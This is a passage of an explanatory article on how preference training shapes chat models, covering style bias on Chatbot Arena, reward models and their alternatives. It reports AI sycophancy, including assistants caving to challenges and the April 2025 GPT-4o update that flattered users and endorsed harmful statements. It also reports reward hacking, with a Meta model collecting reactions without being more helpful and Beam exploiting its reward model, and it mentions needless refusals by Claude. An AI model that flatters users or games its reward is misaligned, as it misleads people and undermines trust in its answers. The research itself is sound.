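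LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to people's votes on Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS ran. It added four features to the Bradley–Terry formula: the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Each difference is relative to the total, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a large gap and 500 against 520 as a small one. Length had by far the largest effect, at about 43 Elo points per unit on the normalised scale, compared with 3 to 5 for each of the others.

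With these features held equal, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok 2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The version of GPT-4o then in ChatGPT stayed first. GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model, and its high rank had puzzled many people. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributed the rank to a distinctive style of lists and line breaks, and also to Claude refusing slightly too many requests. Style control leaves the effect of refusals in the score, rightly, because a needless refusal is a real fault.

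Style can make an answer better, especially in conversation, so it may be wrong to remove its effect from scores. As LMSYS puts it, for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". In Lambert's moon-landing example, only the way one answer was told made it right for a child. A numbered list helps someone follow a recipe, and an answer that works through a problem step by step is both longer and better. LMSYS cites this last case as a reason for caution, because its method can't separate length that helps from length that merely impresses. Correcting for style may therefore remove some quality along with the bias present in raw scores.

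Good presentation helps readers use what an answer contains, but it can also hide what is missing, as it did in the models that imitated ChatGPT. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) reports that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of a model's quality. The cleanest way to test whether style helps readers would be to change only an answer's length or formatting and measure whether people understand it better. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind, but its published figures come from ordinary votes.

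### Where the preference signal lies

Raters may also decide early in their reading. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on preference pairs, both with whole answers and with the end of each answer cut off. Trained on whole answers, it was right on 75.85% of the pairs in RewardBench, compared with 76.35% when trained on only the first 40% of each answer and 69.92% when trained on the first quarter. With another dataset, removing the second half of every answer raised accuracy from 65.96% to 72.16%.

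An answer's opening can show whether the model understood the request, whether it refuses and what tone it takes, and an answer that starts well often continues well. These results therefore don't prove that raters stopped reading. But cutting answers this way would remove any mistake in the last paragraph of a long explanation, and it barely hurt the reward model's performance. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated answers can improve test scores while moving models further from what people value. Their DPO model also differed from its starting point mainly in the first tokens of an answer, much as Lin and colleagues had found when comparing chat models with base models.

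In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of two finished chat models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, without changing their weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. One feature responded to dashes, and another to the beginnings of paragraphs. The researchers then trained a small adapter to strengthen or weaken the features so that the model favoured the chosen answers in UltraFeedback over the rejected ones.

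For the 2-billion-parameter model, this lowered the preference loss from 6.99 to 2.58. Ferrao and colleagues then switched off parts of what the adapter had learned. Removing its changes to style features, such as lists, punctuation and formatting, raised the loss to 5.12, while removing its changes to features for honesty, ethics and safety raised it only to 2.63. Style thus accounted for about 58% of the improvement and the other group for about 1%. In the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%.

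The adapter didn't make either model better to talk to. The smaller model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 8.5% to 1.0%, and the larger one's fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. The adapter was trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no frozen copy of the starting model and therefore no KL penalty. The researchers think the adapter pushed style features to extremes because this penalty was missing. When they trained new adapters that couldn't change the style features, the win rates recovered slightly, to 2.9% and 5.6%, and TruthfulQA scores rose.

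The experiment shows what a small model can exploit in a popular set of preference pairs. It is weak evidence about how preference training works when it succeeds, because this training failed. An AI model also sorted the features into groups from short descriptions, and its sorting agreed only moderately with human sorting.

A broader comparison found no common pattern in how preference training changes models internally. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six preference methods to three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They tested how easily a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to predict which of two answers people preferred. DPO made this harder in two of the three models, PPO changed little, and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, made it easier. The account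 for Gemma, which is based on one method and one model family, may therefore not hold for others.

In the same experiment, most of the methods changed the average score on MT-Bench by less than 0.3 points out of 10. The exception was ORPO, which cut the Llama model's score from 6.33 to 2.12. All three models had already been through post-training, so they had less room to improve but could still get much worse.

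### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy can mislead people about things that matter to them, while length and formatting may just waste their time. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy. The assistants gave more praise when users said they had written a poem or liked an argument, and were harsher about the same text when users said they disliked it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they named the right poet when asked directly.

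The assistants also gave in under mild pressure. When the researchers replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, accuracy fell by up to 27%, for Llama 2, when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues examined some of that feedback: 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers had made in 2022. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted

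P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they're equal, and each α is the weight raters gave that feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal, so the two preferences conflict whenever the user is wrong.

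No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but preference training can magnify a small bias. If raters choose the reply that agrees with the user 56% of the time instead of 50%, the reward gap is 0.24. Suppose an SFT model agrees with a mistaken user 10% of the time, and nothing else distinguishes the replies. By the reweighting formula, the best policy agrees 23% of the time if β is 0.25, and 55% of the time if β is 0.1.

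Real reward models reward many things at once. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model behind Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a less sycophantic scorer by giving the same preference model a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. When this version picked the best of N answers, the results were more truthful than when the original did. The preference model could evidently detect truthful answers to some degree, but it didn't always score them highest.

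*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) followed five families of open models from the base model through SFT and preference training to release. The base models largely lacked the habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objects, but the models at every later stage had it. Because the habit was already present after SFT, before preference training, preference pairs can't be the only cause. Example answers may teach it too, especially if an earlier chat model wrote them. When the user named an alternative answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

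Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that researchers measure sycophancy without asking people how they perceive the replies. A user may see an apology as polite even if a test counts it as sycophantic. The objection is stronger for questions of tone than for factual cases like one of Sharma's examples, in which GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then switched to India when challenged.

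### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, as it explained in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful statements.

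In the reinforcement learning stage of such updates, OpenAI adds together several reward signals with different weights, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory of past conversations, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

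A small change in the weights given to reward signals can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the frank reply leads by 0.4. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. At a β of 0.1, the first setting multiplies the odds of the frank reply by about 55, and the second divides them by about 7.

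Thumbs ratings also differ from raters' comparisons because the user sees only one reply, so a person who approves of flattery may never have seen a franker answer. Users also click at once, before they have acted on the advice. OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

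OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were thinking more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had no specific test for. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

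By the weekend after the release, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This is some of the best evidence that reward signals strongly shape conversation, because OpenAI's updates of this kind consist of new post-training and people noticed the change in the model's manner within days. It isn't a controlled experiment, since several things changed together and OpenAI has published no measurements of each. The repair is also weak evidence that instructions shape conversation, because a few lines of them undid part of what the training had done. The episode raises doubts about win rates too, since users preferred the model in the trial,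 and many studies of preference training rely on the same kind of evidence.

In 2025, Meta researchers described training a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a "love" reaction, then using the predictions in reinforcement learning. In live tests, love reactions rose by 28%. The chat model also learned to collect reactions without being more helpful, and the researchers had to balance this reward against others.

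### Llama 4 and the voting sites

In the same month as the GPT-4o update, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a very high rating on Chatbot Arena for one of them, Maverick. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version developers could download. The site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and when they added the downloadable version, it ranked far lower. Since both were versions of Maverick, the gap presumably came from later training, which means a developer can greatly change a model's position on such a ranking without a new base model.

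Arena extended its style correction to cover emojis and tone, using an AI model to sort each chatbot's replies by tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies won 64% of the time against neutral ones, a lead of 100 Elo points, and 78% of the time against negative ones. When the formula controlled for tone, emojis and formatting, the experimental Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 3 dropped in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose noticeably.

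Voters rewarded some very negative replies as well as cheerful ones. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena attributes this to users who ask a chatbot to roast them and prefer one that does it properly. The Zephyr model had become worse at this kind of request after DPO. Tone is therefore partly a matter of doing what the user asked, so removing its effect from the score also removes some of the credit for following the request. Arena also warns that friendly answers may tend to be better for other reasons.

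That spring, critics of the site also argued that some companies tested several variants in private and disclosed only the scores they wanted. They said makers of proprietary models received much more of the site's voting data than makers of open ones, which helped those companies fit their models to the site's voters.

Choosing the best of several variants inflates a score even if they're all equally good. If the ratings have random errors, the highest of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, or 15 Elo points if the standard deviation is 10. New votes after release will correct this error, but they won't remove the advantage of a variant that really does appeal more to the site's voters, whether through better answers or through emojis. In that case, private testing works like best-of-N selection with the public as the reward model.

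The site defended private testing as a way for developers to learn which version people like best. That is a fair description, and such testing is a sensible use of votes for a company that wants a popular chatbot. But it makes the ranking less useful to people whose needs differ from the voters'. Among 115 of the site's active users, individual rankings of the models differed sharply from the overall ranking.

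### Loss of variety

People who disagree about what makes a good answer also lose something in the training itself. Suppose an SFT model answers a request for a birthday poem with a funny poem half the time and a tender one half the time, and 60% of raters prefer the funny one. The odds in its favour among raters are 1.5 to 1. By the reweighting formula, the odds that the best policy writes the funny poem are

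1.5^(1/β)

With β equal to 1, the policy would match the raters, writing a funny poem 60% of the time. With β at 0.25 it does so 84% of the time, and at 0.1, 98%. The tender poem has then nearly disappeared, even though four in ten raters preferred it and the reward model learned the raters' preferences exactly.

In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared models at each stage of training and found that RLHF models handled unfamiliar kinds of prompt better than SFT models but gave much less varied answers to any one prompt. The gain could outweigh the loss for someone who wants one reliable answer to a factual question, but this is less likely for someone who asks for ten story plots or regenerates an answer they didn't like.

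Win rates can't measure this loss of variety. A judge sees one answer from each model, so a model that always writes the kind of poem most people prefer wins more often than one that sometimes writes another kind. Sampling several answers to the same prompt would reveal the difference, but most of the comparisons behind the gains in earlier sections used only one answer per model.

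## Whether the preferences must come from humans, 2022 to 2026

Collecting people's choices is slow and expensive. By the end of 2022, language models could follow written instructions well enough to make the choices instead, and researchers began training chat models on the models' choices. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and it differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) only in the source of the labels. If AI labels work as well as human ones, chat models may not need any human preference data to converse well. But that depends on how the AI judge learned what a good answer is, and many judges are chat models that were themselves trained with RLHF.

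### Anthropic's written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness but kept them for helpfulness. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it would explain how to get into a neighbour's wifi. They had it answer such a request, then repeatedly criticise its answer according to a written principle and rewrite it. They used the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning.

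The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model chose between them according to one of 16 principles. One principle asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers used the probability that this model gave to each answer as the label, so a label could be 70% where a single human choice is all or nothing. If q is the label for answer A, the reward model's loss is lowest when

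r_A − r_B = log(q / (1 − q))

A label of 60% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, and a label of 99% to a gap of 4.6. Whenever the judge wrote out its reasoning first, it became almost certain of its choice, so its labels corresponded to large reward gaps and the resulting chat models gave more extreme answers. Limiting these labels to between 40% and 60% led to better behaviour.

The final reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied more than 40% of the data. Crowdworkers found the resulting chat models more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels, without much loss of helpfulness. The new models also explained their objections and almost never gave stock refusals.

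The comparison between human and AI judges was uneven. In the final test, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless. The workers who had supplied the older harmlessness labels had no such instruction, and Bai and colleagues think their choices rewarded evasion. The models trained on those labels had therefore learned a different standard from the one used in the test. The result shows that a short list of principles can replace tens of thousands of human choices about harm, but not that an AI judge is better than people given the same instructions.

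Written principles also make mistakes easier to correct. Overtrained models became harsh towards users who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Correcting the same fault in human data would have meant collecting new labels.

### Human and AI labels for the same pairs

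Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two sources of labels directly. They took pairs that people had already labelled, from OpenAI's work on summaries and Anthropic's on helpful and harmless dialogue. One reward model learned from the human labels and another from the choices of PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. Each then trained a copy of the same, much smaller policy, and human evaluators ranked the answers:

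| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

In dialogue, training on AI labels added about 92 Elo points and training on human labels about 100, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a separate test of harmlessness, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% for the SFT model. Both kinds of preference training made answers longer, but both still beat SFT after a correction for length. The researchers estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

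PaLM 2 matched the human choice on only about 69% of the helpfulness pairs, which seems too low for such a close result. But random mistakes do little harm if there are enough labels. Suppose that a share q of raters prefer answer A, and mistakes flip a share e of the labels at random. The share of labels in favour of A is then q′, where

q′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(q − ½)

If 70% of raters prefer A to B and 20% of labels are flipped at random, 62% of the labels still favour A. The reward model still learns to rank A above B, but by a smaller margin. Mistakes that consistently favour long or flattering answers don't cancel out.

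The human labels were also noisy. Anthropic's crowdworkers had often disagreed with its researchers, so their labels are easier to match than those of careful experts. Human choices also guided the AI judge, because Lee and colleagues tried several versions of its instructions and used the ones that led it to agree best with a few thousand human labels.

PaLM 2 Large had been trained to follow instructions but had not gone through reinforcement learning, so its judgements didn't come from earlier RLHF. Another experiment went further and used the policy's own starting checkpoint as the judge. The checkpoint rated each new answer from 1 to 10, and these ratings served directly as rewards, without a reward model. Human evaluators preferred the trained policy to its starting checkpoint 66% of the time in helpful dialogue, a lead of about 115 Elo points.

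This is good evidence that a model can improve its conversation without learning from human preference pairs. A model trained on a lot of human writing can apparently recognise some better answers even when it doesn't usually write them. But the experiment used small policies from 2023 and doesn't show how far a model can improve by its own judgement.

### GPT-4 as the rater

Open developers usually chose a stronger judge. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the dataset that Pang and colleagues later used. They collected 63,967 instructions and had four of 17 chat models answer each one. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave its reasons. The researchers gave it all four answers together so that it would apply the same standard to each. Each set of four answers produced up to six pairs for comparison,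 for a total of about 340,000 pairs.

The researchers trained a reward model on these grades and used it to train UltraLM, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters. UltraLM's average win rate over three benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The researchers also trained the reward model on human judgements (Anthropic's helpfulness choices, OpenAI's summary comparisons and votes on Reddit), although the project is known as a success for AI feedback.

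GPT-4 both labeled the training data and graded the result, so the model may have learned only to produce answers GPT-4 rates highly. To check this, Cui and colleagues had three student annotators judge 266 of the test comparisons. The students' average win rate for the trained model was 64.3%, close to GPT-4's 67.3%, but the two agreed much less on individual benchmarks. The students preferred the trained model more often than GPT-4 did on Evol-Instruct (68.1% against 57.1%) and less often on UltraChat (46.3% against 61.0%), and much of the agreement in the average came from such differences cancelling out.

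In a separate check on 400 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. It agreed with their majority vote 68.6% of the time. An AI judge can therefore predict a group's choice better than an individual member's. This helps train a model that most people like, but does little for a user whose tastes differ from the majority's.

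Adding human preference data to a reward model's training mainly improved its predictions for the people who had supplied the data. A reward model trained only on GPT-4's grades correctly predicted 66.7% of the choices made by Anthropic's crowdworkers. Adding the human datasets, which included some of those workers' choices, raised this to 71.0%. On WebGPT, whose human labels neither model was trained on, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 65.2%.

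Unlike the judge in Google's experiment, GPT-4 had been trained with RLHF. Its grades therefore partly reflect what OpenAI's raters liked, as ChatGPT's answers did when developers used them for supervised training. So the gain that Pang and colleagues' Llama model got from UltraFeedback is partly an indirect benefit of human preference data.

A strong chat model that can judge answers can also write them. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested which use works better. The usual recipe at the time was to fine-tune on answers from GPT-3.5, then run DPO on GPT-4's choices. This raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points for some base models. But supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts did as well or better for every base model tested. After that, DPO on GPT-4's choices added little.

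The gains from AI feedback had come largely from replacing a weak teacher with a strong one. Sharma and colleagues point out that this weakens the case for AI preference labels more than for human ones. People find it easier to choose an answer than to write one, while GPT-4 can write an answer as easily as compare two. Their tests also used the same model to judge answers in training and evaluation, which should have favoured preference training.

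The quality of the instructions may matter more than the source of the preference labels. Some UltraFeedback instructions are too vague for any model to answer well. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, August 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite weak instructions, then generated new response pairs and labelled them with an existing reward model. DPO on pairs from the original instructions raised Llama 3 8B's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 from 7.5% to 11.9%. With the rewritten instructions, the score reached 18.8%, roughly double the gain in Elo points. Mistral 7B improved much less, from 13.0% to 14.6%.

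### Judges that write reasons, and rubrics

Generative reward models need more computation than ordinary ones when they explain their verdicts. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, trained a 14-billion-parameter judge that gives an immediate verdict and writes an explanation only when it is unsure. It measures confidence as

c = |log(P(A) / P(B))|

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of choosing each answer. The usual cut-off is 5, so the judge skips the explanation only if it favours one answer by odds of at least 148 to 1. The table gives its accuracy on three collections of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better:

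| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary reward model tested, 70 billion parameters | 95.1 | 73.8 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 72.5 | 59.8 |
| CAMEL, immediate verdict | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 |
| CAMEL, always with an explanation | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 |

Writing an explanation helped judges most on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, while the larger ordinary reward model remained best on RewardBench. Training on preference data also let a small judge beat GPT-4o on all three benchmarks. These benchmarks measure how well a model judges, and Raychev and colleagues found with stories that training with a more accurate judge can still produce a worse writer.

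A generative judge also needs instructions. CAMEL's instructions rank safety first, then accuracy and relevance, then completeness and usefulness, with length to be ignored. Such a list is a statement of preferences, written by a few researchers rather than implied by many raters' choices.

Rubrics take this further by giving the judge separate criteria for each task. Lambert describes them as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can't check. The number of criteria and the scoring rule both affect how much room the reward leaves for improvement. If a task has 22 criteria and a model meets each one 95% of the time independently, it meets all 22 only 32% of the time. Its average score would already be 95%, so rewarding the average leaves far less room for improvement than rewarding only responses that meet every criterion.

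### Whose preferences count

The term "human preferences" covers the preferences of several different groups. Developers have relied on contractors, crowdworkers, ChatGPT's users and Arena's voters, who want different things from a chatbot and judge it in different situations.

For the PRISM dataset, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and recorded their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot. The participants then rated replies from 21 models in about 8,000 live conversations. The researchers found that it matters which people a developer asks. A larger sample from the same group of contractors wouldn't make up for leaving other people out.

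How raters' judgments are combined matters too. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) compare reward models with voting systems in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They show that with unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the average share of raters who prefer it to another answer drawn at random from the pool.

Five raters might compare three birthday poems. Three of them like the funny poem best, then the plain one, then the tender one. The other two prefer the plain poem, then the tender one, then the funny one. The funny poem beats each of the others with 60% of raters, so its average score is 0.6. The plain poem gets 40% against the funny one and 100% against the tender one, an average of 0.7. The reward model would therefore rank the plain poem highest, although most raters prefer the funny one. Halpern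 and colleagues note the old objection that Borda scores favour bland choices that nobody minds over distinctive ones that some people love.

If the developer first reduces each pair to a majority vote, the funny poem wins both of its comparisons and comes first, so the model learns to write a different poem from the same ratings. The pool of answers can also change the result. If it contained three more near-copies of the plain poem, and raters divided evenly between the copies, the plain poem's score would fall to 0.58 and the funny one would move ahead.

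Even with written principles, someone must choose them and settle conflicts between them. Anthropic's researchers said they chose their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a larger group of people should develop future ones.

### How Reflection trained Beam

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that combines human labels, AI judges and written criteria. Beam is the American company's first model with freely downloadable weights. Reflection built it mainly for coding and reasoning but trained it separately for conversation.

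Human annotators compared Beam's answers with those of other models. They also graded each answer from 1 to 5 on nine attributes: safety, correctness, following constraints, understanding the user's intent, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone. Five people labelled each pair, and Reflection averaged the three labels that agreed most closely. This reduces noise but also discards disagreement, so in a choice between A and B, a 3–2 split would count as unanimous.

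Reflection collected new labels every two weeks, using 200 to 300 prompts and answers from its latest checkpoints. With one pair per prompt and five judgements per pair, 250 prompts would require 1,250 judgements a round. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. Beam needed so few because the labels served mainly to adjust AI judges. Reflection tested many versions of the instructions for its evaluation judge and kept those that made the judge agree best with people. It also used human labels to calibrate the generative reward model used in training.

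The regular labels showed that people's priorities changed as the model improved. Coverage influenced their choices most when early checkpoints were weak, but focus became more important later. People may care most about missing information when an answer is incomplete, and start to notice padding once they have everything they need. A reward model trained only on the early labels would have kept rewarding more coverage after people had stopped wanting it.

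For training, Reflection used public prompts, mostly general-knowledge and advice questions, and kept only the user's first message. Beam wrote a group of answers to each prompt, and the reward model compared each one with a fixed answer from another model. It gave one of five verdicts, from strongly worse to strongly better, which became a reward between 0 and 1. The training algorithm, GRPO, then made answers with above-average rewards for their group more likely and the others less likely:

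advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happened when Beam always beat the fixed answer, so Reflection had to compare it with stronger models as it improved.

The first version of this training peaked early and then collapsed because Beam learned to exploit the reward model. Stronger judges and better comparison answers stopped the collapse, but the second version soon levelled off. Reflection then fixed further exploits, and scores rose throughout the third version. The reward model still gave longer answers higher scores, so Reflection subtracted a penalty for length. Two more AI graders penalised answers that added unnecessary material, such as needless follow-up questions, or withheld useful content. Human labels determined how much weight each grader's warnings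 received.

Reflection tracked progress with the evaluation judge, which compared Beam with six other models on 455 prompts. It set the rating of GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese open model, at 1000. Beam reached about 1044, which implied that people would prefer it to GLM-5.2 in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%.

Such close agreement is partly luck, because with 300 prompts, about the size of a large labelling round, the human figure would have a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points. But the result suggests that the judge wasn't badly wrong about the finished model. It is also evidence that the policy hadn't exploited its AI judges, since a policy that had would normally do much worse with people.

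### What Beam's scores can be credited to

Reflection also gives results from before reinforcement learning. Successive revisions of the SFT stage raised Beam's implied win rate against GLM-5.2 from about 24% to 37%. The Elo formula gives the approximate ratings:

| Version of Beam | Win rate against GLM-5.2 | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Early SFT version | 24% | 800 |
| Later SFT version, before reinforcement learning | 37% | 910 |
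| Released model | 56.5% | 1044 |

Better supervised training therefore added about 100 points, and everything after it added about 135. Those 135 points came partly from the reward model and partly from other parts of the training.

The same stage of reinforcement learning rewarded Beam for following instructions, staying faithful to documents, refusing unsafe requests and admitting ignorance. On factual questions, a correct answer earned 1, declining to answer earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0, so declining scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. People who compare answers will notice fewer false claims and better compliance with their requests, even though a preference reward may not have produced either improvement.

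The released model also received this training only indirectly. Reflection trained one version of Beam for conversation and another for coding and reasoning, then trained a third, the released model, to learn from both. The third model began with supervised training on data that included the other two models' answers. It then wrote its own answers and adjusted its word probabilities towards those of whichever teacher suited the task, with no reward model involved. The conversational version was the only teacher for ordinary chat, but both taught instruction-following. The final model scored 79.3 on an instruction-following test and the conversational teacher scored 77.3, so learning from both could improve on that teacher. Reflection's comparison of the three models has no rating for conversation, so the effect of this step on the 1044 is unknown.

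The SFT stage also influenced how much reinforcement learning could achieve. When Reflection rewrote the reasoning in its chat examples to be shorter and less formulaic, Beam's initial rating didn't change, but it then improved much faster under the same reinforcement learning. The company also used a formula to predict how common a behaviour would become during training:

rate of change in log-odds = c × g × p × (1 − p)

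Here p is the share of answers that show the behaviour, g is its advantage in reward, measured in standard deviations, and c is a constant fitted to one earlier run. A behaviour found in 1% of answers spreads about 25 times more slowly than one with the same advantage found in half of them. This formula describes how quickly training moves towards the end point given by the reweighting formula. A related formula predicted the reward gains across 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79. Some of the gain during reinforcement learning therefore depends on behaviours that the example answers had introduced.

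Part of the 100 points credited to SFT may have come from earlier preference training. Reflection often used answers from older Beam checkpoints as SFT examples, and at least some of those checkpoints had already been through reinforcement learning.

The preference reward contributed less to Beam's multi-turn conversation because it applied only to answers to a first message. Beam's supervised examples included simulated conversations of up to 32 turns, which began with real users' prompts.

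### What developers have disclosed

Developers have disclosed different details about how they use human preferences. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for GPT-4o, but not how much the ratings had contributed. Meta's researchers reported an increase in "love" reactions, which doesn't necessarily mean the answers were better. NVIDIA reported how many preference pairs it used to train its reward models.

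Reflection gives much more detail about how it used human labels, but its account leaves out who the annotators were, where they lived and how many took part. It also doesn't name the language model that the reward model was built on, so outsiders can't tell whether that model had already learned from another company's raters. And it gives no score for a version of Beam trained the same way but without the preference reward, a comparison that would show what that reward added.
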